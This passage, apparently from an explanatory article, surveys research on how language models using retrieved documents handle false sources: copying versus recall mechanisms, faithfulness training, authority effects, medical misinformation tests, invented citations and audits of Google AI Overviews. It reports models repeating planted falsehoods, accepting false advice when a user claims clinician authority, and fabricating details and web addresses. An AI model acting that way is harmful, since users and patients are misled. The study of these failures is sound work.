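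They also put a paragraph about plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question. This filler should not affect any sensible estimate of s or p, but about 128 tokens of it raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model. In several newer models, the same filler lowered that share. The models in this study have at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of these swings may not carry over to the largest models.

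A fluent passage elaborating on the false statement made all 31 models in the study more likely to repeat it than the bare statement did. This is a problem for RAG, because retrieved documents are usually fluent passages.

### Copying and recall inside the model

A language model is a stack of layers, and most layers have two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to where the model is writing the next one. Some of them, called copying heads, tend to reproduce the words they draw on. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and hold much of what the model learned in training. Every component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the final total determines the next word.

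When the leaflet gives 8 tablets and the model learned 4, copying heads push the output towards "8" and feed-forward layers push it towards "4". In this simplified account, the model writes the wrong answer when the push towards "8" is stronger, even though it contains the right one.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured both influences in Llama-2-7B. They measured how much stored knowledge a feed-forward layer added by comparing the model's next-word probabilities just before and after that layer. They measured how much an attention head used the document by comparing the meaning of each new word with the parts of the document that the head had focused on. In answers that departed from their documents, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads scored lower on document use than in faithful answers, and the later feed-forward layers added more stored knowledge. Tampering with the copying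 heads or these feed-forward layers also disrupted faithful answers more than tampering with other components, which suggests that these components help cause the behaviour.

Sun and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which the documents were accurate and the model should have copied them. Their repair strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers whenever an answer seems to be departing from its document. With a wrong document, it would presumably make the model more likely to repeat the error, although they didn't test that.

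Some attention heads that seemed to check whether copied text was true suppress copying in general. Earlier researchers had found that these heads suppress false statements in the prompt, but *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that they suppress true statements too. Turning them up would therefore make a model ignore good documents along with bad ones.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for whatever sets the balance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on false statements such as "The capital of France is London", each paired with an instruction either to ignore the context or to use nothing else. They then searched the model's internal state for a single direction that separated the two instructions, and found one after layer 16 of 32. If h is the internal state (a long list of numbers) and u is the direction, they replaced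 h with

h − (u·h)u + cu

This replaces the component of h along u with a chosen value, c. With no instruction in the prompt, the model should answer "London" when c = 6 and "Paris" when c = −6.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as a success only if both settings of the direction gave the intended answer. The model succeeded on 83% of questions without written instructions, compared with 95% with them. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the standard version of Llama, which hadn't had the special training and did much worse with written instructions, so the training didn't create the direction. They also found similar directions in Gemma-2 and Mistral.

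Inside the model, the instruction registers in layers 12 to 16, but the context's answer becomes likely only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues hypothesize that the model sets the knob first and that later layers then load the matching answer. If ordinary RAG prompts work this way, the model picks a source before it has the two answers to compare. This can't be the full explanation, because the ClashEval models followed "300 mg" less readily than "45 mg", so the number itself must have affected which source they followed.

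Copying also seems to be easier to induce than recall, according to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026). To copy, a model only has to reproduce a word already in its context, whereas recall requires it to have stored the fact.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found the same division of labour in models that also take images, with attention favouring what is in the picture and feed-forward layers favouring stored knowledge. But individual components may not have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads that favoured the context switched to favouring memory, and the reverse, when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly, so a developer can't simply find the copying heads once and turn them down.

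### Training a model to stay with its documents

Companies that use RAG usually want answers from their own files, not from what the model learned in training. One way to encourage this is to train the model on passages with altered facts, as Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2021. A passage might give London as the capital of France, with "London" marked as the correct answer. Each time the model answers "Paris", training adjusts it to rely less on recall and more on the passage.

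The model learns to read the passage, as intended. But these examples never reward it for noticing that the passage is false, because the false answer always counts as correct. In terms of the betting rule, the training teaches the model to act as if s were 1. Minder and colleagues avoid this by including examples with the opposite instruction, but then someone has to decide which instruction to give.

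The general training that turns a raw model into an assistant has no such consistent effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this training, Qwen3 models gave the remembered answer 12.7 points less often after it. The Instruct version of Ministral-3 gave it 20.9 points more often, while the Reasoning version gave it 5.0 points less often. So knowing that a model has had this training doesn't help predict how it will treat a wrong document.

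Developers can also apply the pressure without training, through the prompt or the way the model picks its words. Some word-picking methods compare the model's word probabilities with and without the document, then boost the words that the document makes more likely. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, looked at the errors that remain with these methods. They used two sets of questions whose passages contradict what models learned in training, and counted the passage's answer as correct. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error.

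| Method | Kept the prior answer (MuSiQue / SQuAD) | Took the wrong thing from the passage (MuSiQue / SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% / 16.4% | 5.2% / 7.1% |
| Prompt to stay with the context | 9.0% / 9.0% | 6.4% / 14.1% |
| Adjusted word choice | 7.3% / 9.0% | 14.3% / 16.4% |

Both methods made models less likely to fall back on their prior answers, but more likely to misread the passage. Across the two columns combined, adjusted word choice produced more errors than ordinary RAG on both sets. Zhang and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's knowledge also damages its ability to interpret text. That's plausible, since background knowledge helps people read too, but the error counts alone don't prove it.

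### Authority, relevance and style

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested what sways a model when web pages disagree. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing for each side. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only the text provided. A paragraph's win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

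They then edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, made little difference or lowered the win rate. Starting the text with a statement that it was about the question, followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially.

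In a RAG system, the retriever picks passages that resemble the question, and the model then favours those that resemble it most. In four of the five models that Wan and colleagues tested (all but GPT-4), a passage's win rate rose with the same kind of similarity score that retrievers use. A false page written to match a common question would therefore benefit at both stages. These models date from 2023, however, and newer ones may be less influenced by this similarity.

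Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models mostly couldn't tell who had published a page. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, filled this gap with 13 open-weight models. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset, NeoQA, so that no model could have a prior answer. For each description they made a second version with one detail changed, such as a person's nationality, and showed the model both versions as tables. They recorded the probability that the model would choose table A, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change:

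preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers also did better. So models respond to authority when the source is named, but they don't seem to respond to the signs of careful work that Wan and colleagues added to the text.

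Favouring a government agency over a stranger is reasonable if agencies are right more often, because then their s is higher. But a label or a format is easy to imitate, and a trustworthy source can also contain a mistake. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, says they used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

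In Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate, study shows* (2026), study co-leader Girish Nadkarni reported that 20 models accepted about 32% of the false content overall (Mount Sinai's announcement puts the number of models at nine). They accepted almost 47% of the false content in discharge notes and 9% of it in Reddit posts. They were also more likely to accept a false recommendation when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed it.

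The hospital notes and Reddit posts differed in their claims as well as their format, so format may not explain the whole gap between 47% and 9%. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models had probably seen them debunked, while physicians invented the recommendations in the notes for the study. A fair test of the format would put the same false claim in both places. The user's claim to be a clinician is better evidence of an authority effect, because researchers can vary it without changing the medical claim.

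Models don't always follow the more credible source, either. When Schuster and colleagues repeated the information from the less credible source, some models switched to it. A second copy from the same source adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change s. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preference for more credible sources.

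## How can one answer be both unfaithful to its source and wrong?

An answer is both unfaithful and wrong when a model rejects a wrong document but still gives a wrong answer, or when it departs from a correct document and makes a mistake. The model may keep a wrong prior answer, misread the document, combine facts that don't belong together, invent something to fill a gap, or replace the document's error with a different one. The cause affects which fix will work. For example, a fuller document can prevent some inventions, but it won't help a model that misreads.

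### Keeping a wrong answer when the document is right

Suppose the painkiller's leaflet correctly gives a maximum of 4 tablets, but the model learned 6 in training and answers 6. The answer is false because the model learned the wrong number, and it is unfaithful because it contradicts the leaflet in the model's context.

This was fairly rare in ClashEval, the test with altered web pages. Wu and colleagues also gave models the unaltered pages and counted how often a model kept a wrong prior answer. They separately counted "third answers", which match neither the page nor the prior answer.

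| Model | Right page, wrong prior: kept prior | Right page, wrong prior: third answer | Wrong page, right prior: third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 6.8% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.1% | 16.6% | 26.3% |

The page is right in the first two columns, so together they give a double-failure rate of up to 9.7% for GPT-4o and 20.7% for Llama 3. Both models gave stubborn answers at the same rate, 4.1%, so the whole difference comes from third answers.

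These totals are upper limits, because some third answers may be refusals. A model that replies "I can't tell from this page" is unhelpful but hasn't made a false claim about the drug. Neither the paper nor the dataset's data card, *ClashEval Supplemental Material* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), explains how refusals were counted.

### Misreading the document

Some third answers probably come from misreading. With the correct page, Llama 3 answered 97.5% of questions about dates correctly but only 52.4% of those about Olympic records. The records come from tables full of similar numbers, where it's easy to pick the wrong row. (Part of the gap could be formatting, since there are several ways to write a race time.)

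Extra documents give a model more chances to pick the wrong figure. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each correct page, Claude Opus's rate of third answers rose from 5.7% to 15.5%, and GPT-4o's from 5.6% to 8.8%. So the extra documents gave some protection against altered pages, but they also led to more mistakes (or refusals) when the page was correct.

A misreading can be subtle. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. One document recommended having a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model advised going between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". It took that range from the document but attached it to the wrong recommendation. In a more obvious error, a model summarized a news story about 500 injured people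 whom rescuers had sent to Kathmandu, mostly by road, and said the rescuers had airlifted them.

Small slips like these can matter in technical work, where one wrong character can break a command. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted the errors of an assistant that answers from software manuals. The largest group was commands, field names, version numbers and other details that the model copied inaccurately, even though it had the relevant text. Unsupported additions made up only 4% of the errors. In another 19%, the retriever had failed to find the right passage.

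Zhang and colleagues found that pushing a model to stick to its documents can make it misread them more often. They sorted the errors by asking each question with and without the passage. If a wrong answer was the same both times, they called it an over-confidence error, assuming the model had ignored the passage. If the answer changed to a wrong item from the passage, they called it an incorrect match. They grouped the remaining errors together.

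On average, the methods lowered over-confidence errors by about 6 percentage points and raised incorrect matches by about 6 points. The most extreme method cut over-confidence errors on MuSiQue from 13.6% to 5.7% but raised incorrect matches from 5.2% to 17.7%.

None of these percentages measures how often an answer was both unfaithful and false, because the passages contained altered facts and an "over-confident" model may have given the true answer. An incorrect match is more likely to be both, because the model took the wrong item from the passage.

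Results from their own method, FaithfulRAG, suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. The model writes out relevant facts from its training, then finds the parts of the passage closest to those facts. It drafts an answer from these parts and returns to the full passage if the draft seems unreliable. With a Llama model, this roughly halved over-confidence errors on both sets of questions. Incorrect matches rose only slightly on MuSiQue, from 5.2% to 6.0%, and fell on SQuAD from 7.1% to 3.1%.

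### Combining facts that don't belong together

Suppose the retriever returns two correct leaflets. One is for the ordinary painkiller, with a maximum of 4 tablets a day, and the other is for a double-strength version, with a maximum of 2. If the model answers that the maximum for the double-strength version is 4 tablets a day, it has combined the product from one leaflet with the number from the other. A patient who followed this answer could take twice the maximum dose. A check that only tests whether the product name and the number appear somewhere in the documents would pass it.

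*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a real case in which a model wrongly combined two figures from its documents by adding them, and answered $50 million.

Sometimes the model also invents the connection. According to one document in RAGTruth, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman had no contact with the surviving Beatles until the 2006 Las Vegas premiere of a Beatles show. A model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere. The couple appear to be John and Cynthia Lennon, and John Lennon died in 1980.

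### Filling a gap with an invention

A document can also be accurate but lack a detail that a good answer would normally include. A customer review in RAGTruth praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour" without mentioning a time. The model's description of the restaurant said happy hour ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Those hours are typical, which is probably why the model produced them, but nothing in the context supports them.

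*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a more worrying case in which a model invented a history of Parkinson's disease that wasn't in its documents. In another case, a user asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but not fundraising, so the model should have said it couldn't answer. Instead, it said the company hadn't raised any money. That answer is unfaithful because it treats missing information as evidence that nothing happened, although it might be true by luck.

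RAGTruth gives a rough idea of how often unsupported text is also true. Its six models, all from 2023, wrote 17,790 answers in three tasks: answering questions, describing businesses and summarising news. Annotators marked 14,289 stretches of text that the source contradicted or didn't support. They gave 1,928 of these (13.5%) an extra label for information that was missing from the source but might be true. The share varied by task:

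| Task | Unsupported or contradicted stretches | Labelled as possibly true |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 2,927 | 28.9% |
| Describing businesses | 9,290 | 9.8% |
| Summarising news | 2,072 | 8.4% |

The remaining 86.5% can't all be counted as double failures, because the annotators compared each answer with its source, and the lack of a "possibly true" label doesn't prove that a claim is false. Another 1,642 stretches of text came from blank fields in business listings, which models often treat as "no". If a listing leaves the Wi-Fi field blank and the model writes that the restaurant has no Wi-Fi, the claim is unfaithful, but the listing can't show whether it's false. These blanks accounted for 59% of GPT-4's unsupported text about businesses.

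The share of false claims seems to have been higher in older summaries. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025), Qi, Cao and colleagues reused the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected in 2020. They removed summaries with inconsistent labels, and 92% of the remaining unfaithful ones were also labelled false. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Maynez and colleagues told annotators to count any contradiction of the article as false.

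### Telling true additions from false ones

Many developers use a language model as a judge to label answers automatically. To find answers that are both unfaithful and false, the judge has to detect that a claim isn't in the source and then determine whether it's true. Qi and colleagues tested whether judges can do both.

FHSumBench is a dataset of 1,336 news summaries, of which 501 have an added true description, 410 have an added false one and 425 have no addition. One summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. The true version adds that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom", and the false version calls it "a city in America". The source article has neither description, so both versions are unfaithful, but only the second is also false.

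With a basic prompt, GPT-4o correctly labelled 94.9% of the summaries with false additions, but only 40.5% of those with true additions and 50.6% of those with no addition. A high score on false additions alone doesn't show that a model judges well, because a model that flags almost every summary will catch nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, caught 100% of the false additions but correctly labelled just 1.2% of the summaries with no addition.

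Telling GPT-4o to think step by step made it better at recognising summaries without additions (73.4%) but worse at recognising true additions (21.8%). Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its mistakes on true additions. In 19 cases, it labelled the summary faithful because it either relied on its own knowledge or treated the added information as part of the article. In nine others, it labelled the true addition false.

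One summary correctly called Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which wasn't in the article. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o wrongly labelled the summary false as well as unfaithful. With step-by-step reasoning, it classed the phrase as true but irrelevant and labelled the summary faithful. A developer who uses a judge like this could therefore overcount answers that are both unfaithful and false, and miss additions that are true.

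GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better. The additions are artificial: each is a short description attached to a name, and the false ones are descriptions of something else picked at random. A model's own false additions would probably be more plausible and harder to catch. Qi and colleagues also assumed that every news article was correct, so FHSumBench can't test whether judges detect errors copied from the source.

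### Invented references

A citation implies that a page exists at a certain address and supports the sentence it's attached to. If the model made up the address, this implied claim is false and usually has no basis in the retrieved documents either. An invented reference is therefore an unusually clear example of a claim that is both unfaithful and false, even when the sentence it's attached to is true.

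In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this definition, two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search.

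The research agents invented more references than the ordinary search models only because of Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents may combine parts of addresses from several retrieved pages into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't check either idea without access to the systems' internals.

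Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the definition also counts a real page as hallucinated if it disappeared before the archive copied it, which pushes the rates up. And if the model exactly copies a mistyped link from a retrieved page, this test would count the link as an invention, although it is a propagated source error.

The archive helps to distinguish invented links from dead ones. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's agent failed to load, but roughly two thirds of those had an archived copy, so the pages had once existed. None of the broken addresses from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had an archived copy.

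Broken links are also relatively easy to fix, because a program can test them. On a different set of questions, Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links and let them correct their own citations. GPT-5.1's share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool only checks that a page exists, so a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

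### Replacing one error with another

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the US House Administration Committee. The correct year is 1976, but without a document GPT-4o answered 1975. When they gave it a document with the date changed to 1987, it answered 1977. This looks like a compromise between the document's date and the model's original answer, though one example can't show how the model arrived at it. When they changed the date to 1899 or 2053, GPT-4o sensibly rejected it and gave its original wrong answer, 1975.

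The last column of the ClashEval table shows how often models gave a third answer when the page was wrong and their prior answer was right. For GPT-4o it was 6.5%. That seems small, but GPT-4o followed the wrong page most of the time, so it had few chances to depart from it. Of the answers that did depart from the page, about 17% were third answers. For Llama 3, it was 56%. So even when Llama 3 had known the right answer and didn't follow the wrong page, it usually failed to give the right answer. (Again, some of these may be refusals.)

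These are also the favourable cases, because the model's prior answer was right. Wu and colleagues' table leaves out questions where the page and the prior answer were both wrong, like the one about Thompson. On those questions, a model that rejects the page and returns to its prior answer is always both unfaithful and wrong. More than half of GPT-4o's prior answers in ClashEval were wrong, so there could be many such questions. A developer who counts every departure from a wrong document as a success would therefore overestimate how well a model corrects its sources.

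### The Air Canada chatbot

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these things went wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated that the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought full-price tickets and later applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

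The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". Air Canada still argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

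The chatbot's answer was false and contradicted the page it linked to, but we don't know whether it was unfaithful to its source. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so we don't know whether it used RAG or even a language model. If it retrieved the page on bereavement travel, it either misread the page or kept the wrong answer it would have given without the page. If it instead retrieved an outdated page that still allowed refunds after travel, it repeated its source faithfully, and the source was wrong. An employee could also have written the wrong answer by hand. To tell these apart, an investigator would need a record of the text the chatbot was using when it answered.

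## How often do both failures occur in AI search products?

AI search products usually link to the pages behind an answer, so outsiders can compare the answer with those pages, which nobody could do with Air Canada's chatbot. In 2026, three groups did this for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. A version of Google's Gemini model uses RAG to write each overview from web pages and links to them.

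None of the groups labelled the same claims for both faithfulness and truth, so no one has directly counted double failures or propagated source errors in a product that people use. But the audits narrow the range of possible rates.

### Hard factual questions

The startup Oumi ran its audit at the request of *The New York Times*. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. A program entered each question into Google, saved the overview and collected the passages it linked to. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the passages supported each claim in the overview.

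Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews from early 2026, when Google was using Gemini 3:

| Overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Wrong | 137 | 9% |

Those overviews contained 4,876 claims, which Oumi divided like this:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in correct overviews | 63% | 29% |
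| Claims in wrong overviews | 4% | 4% |

GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, so the second table groups claims by whether the overview was correct, not by whether each claim was true. This makes it different from the four-way count for the painkiller leaflet. If an overview gets the year of a museum's opening wrong but the city right, both claims go in the bottom row. The supported 4% in that row could be wrong answers copied from bad pages or true background from good ones. The unsupported 29% in the top row could be true additions or double failures.

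The claim counts don't tell us much about how often each failure occurs. The 137 wrong overviews contain about 390 claims, roughly half of them supported. Each wrong overview presumably has at least one false claim, for a total of at least 137. Either the supported or the unsupported half could contain that many, so the wrong answers could all be propagated source errors or all be double failures.

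Both failures probably occurred in practice. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* story. The museum opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years and so supported both the false answer and the true one. Another question asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his entry, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, so the answer was both false and unfaithful to its source.

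Unsupported claims were more common in wrong overviews (about half) than in correct ones (about a third). But because there were many more correct overviews, an unsupported claim was still about seven times as likely to come from a correct overview as from a wrong one. An unsupported claim is therefore weak evidence that the main answer is wrong.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes". It said the questions don't reflect what people search for, and that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. An error in the answer key could make a correct overview count as wrong. Google prefers a version of SimpleQA that has about a quarter as many questions and whose answers have been checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other, but three points would still be a third of the 9% error rate. Errors in the key can't affect the support rate for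 claims, because Oumi calculated it without the key.

The support rate may be too low because Oumi counted only the exact passages that the links pointed to. A claim with support two paragraphs further down the page could count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may also have received other text that Google doesn't show.

Oumi also has a commercial interest here, because its post promotes its platform for building models like HallOumi. The company had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders couldn't rerun the audit with the same judge. It checked its judges by hand on a small sample, just 25 overviews for one of the checks.

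In Oumi's chart, which covers only 158 questions, the share of all Google's overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. The *Times* story reports these figures as shares of the correct answers alone, but those shares were about 42% and 60%. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% over the same questions. Google's overviews apparently became more accurate and less faithful at once, which a single score for "hallucination" would obscure.

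### Trending searches

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The *Times* story's widely repeated estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour comes from multiplying Oumi's error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces an overview. If 13.7% of them do, the figure is closer to 7 million, which still assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

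Xu and colleagues used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

| Cited pages | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support the claim, at least loosely | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Disagree with each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023, another 2024) |
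| Contradict the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
| Don't address the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The middle two rows add up to the 4.1% that Xu and colleagues describe as contradicted by or in conflict with the cited pages. Nearly all of the contradicted 2.7% are double failures if the cited pages are nearly always right on those points. Some of the 7.0% will be double failures too, and others will be true additions. If we take the table at face value, between about 2% and 11% of claims are double failures.

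It puts no such limit on propagated source errors, which are somewhere in the 89%.

Two people checked 100 of the judge's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. Missing source text was a bigger problem than the judge's errors. Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media pages, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every claim labeled unsupported or contradicted in the overviews that linked to them, the share of claims with those labels would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

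A claim can also look unsupported because the web page has changed. Support for claims about climate was only 48%, mainly because many of these searches were about the weather, and the forecast had changed by the time the researchers collected the page. Google also responded to the study in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), saying that overviews can draw on several pages and on related searches run in the background. If some of those pages aren't linked, a claim could be faithful to the pages Gemini used and still look unsupported.

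Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and fidelity are "largely independent", which suggests that better sources may not make answers more faithful. They measured quality with a score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and crowd ratings of websites, on which Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The result would make sense if source quality depends on the retriever, which picks the pages, and fidelity depends on the model, which can misrepresent a page from Reuters as easily as one from a blog.

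There is slight evidence that support and source scores are connected across topics, since the five topics with the best support (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) all had sources slightly above the average score. Google may be more careful with some of those topics at both stages. A site's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a particular page is right, so the score can't replace a check for errors that answers repeat from their sources.

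### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University study, came closest to measuring both faithfulness and truth. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had already written criteria for grading the answers to each question.

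Agnoli and colleagues measured faithfulness with HallOumi, a public model related to Oumi's judge. HallOumi rated 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. It was stricter than human coders, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated the true rate at 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

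GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim. An example of such a claim is a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

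### Why the support rates differ so much

The three audits found support for 67%, 89% and about 57% of claims in the same product. They did not measure the same thing:

| Audit | Questions | Text used to check a claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Obscure facts | Only the linked passages | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page the overview cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | Full text of the pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after correction |

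The more text a judge can search, the more likely it is to find support. If an overview cites eight pages and attaches the wrong one to a sentence, Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported and Agnoli and colleagues would not. Both choices are reasonable, because the first tests whether the answer has a basis in its sources and the second tests whether a reader who clicks the link will find support there.

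Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were also harder. That is probably only a small part of the explanation, because HallOumi's support rate was 52.2% even for questions they classed as low in complexity, and 49.9% for short ones. The topic can't be the reason either, because health had the best support of any topic in the audit by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%. Their audit included only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, but so large a gap very likely comes from the methods and the kind of question.

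The units of text being judged also differ. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts, while Agnoli and colleagues treated a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement and passed it if at least half of its factual sentences had support. These differences make it unwise to quote any of the three rates as the single faithfulness rate for AI Overviews.

### The missing link between support and accuracy

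Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For short questions it was 0.06. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

The researchers offer three possible explanations. The cited pages could be outdated or contradict medical consensus, so being faithful to them wouldn't make an answer more accurate. Gemini could be answering mostly from its training, so that the retrieved pages make little difference. Or Gemini could write the answer first and then look for pages to cite. Overviews without citations scored similarly, which fits the last two explanations a little better, but they answered longer and riskier questions, which could also have affected their scores. Telling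 the explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without the search results.

The correlation may also be only 0.01 because the physicians' criteria mostly penalise omissions. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and errors for only 11%. A support rate covers only what an overview contains, so an overview could have perfect support and still lose most of its points by leaving out a warning. HallOumi's mistakes would also weaken any real correlation. The 0.01 therefore doesn't show that an unsupported statement is as likely to be true as a supported one. Testing that would require truth labels for the individual statements.

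A study by 22 public broadcasters gives a rough estimate of how often sourcing problems and factual errors turn up in the same answer. Journalists evaluated news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the broadcasters, reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Assuming that both kinds of problem count as significant issues, the smallest possible overlap is

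31% + 20% − 45% = 6%

and the largest is 20%. So between 6% and 20% of the answers had both. That isn't quite the rate of double failures, because a sourcing problem doesn't always mean an unfaithful claim, and the two problems could be in different sentences.

### False stories on the open web

All these audits used questions for which most of the available pages were presumably right. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested the opposite situation in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

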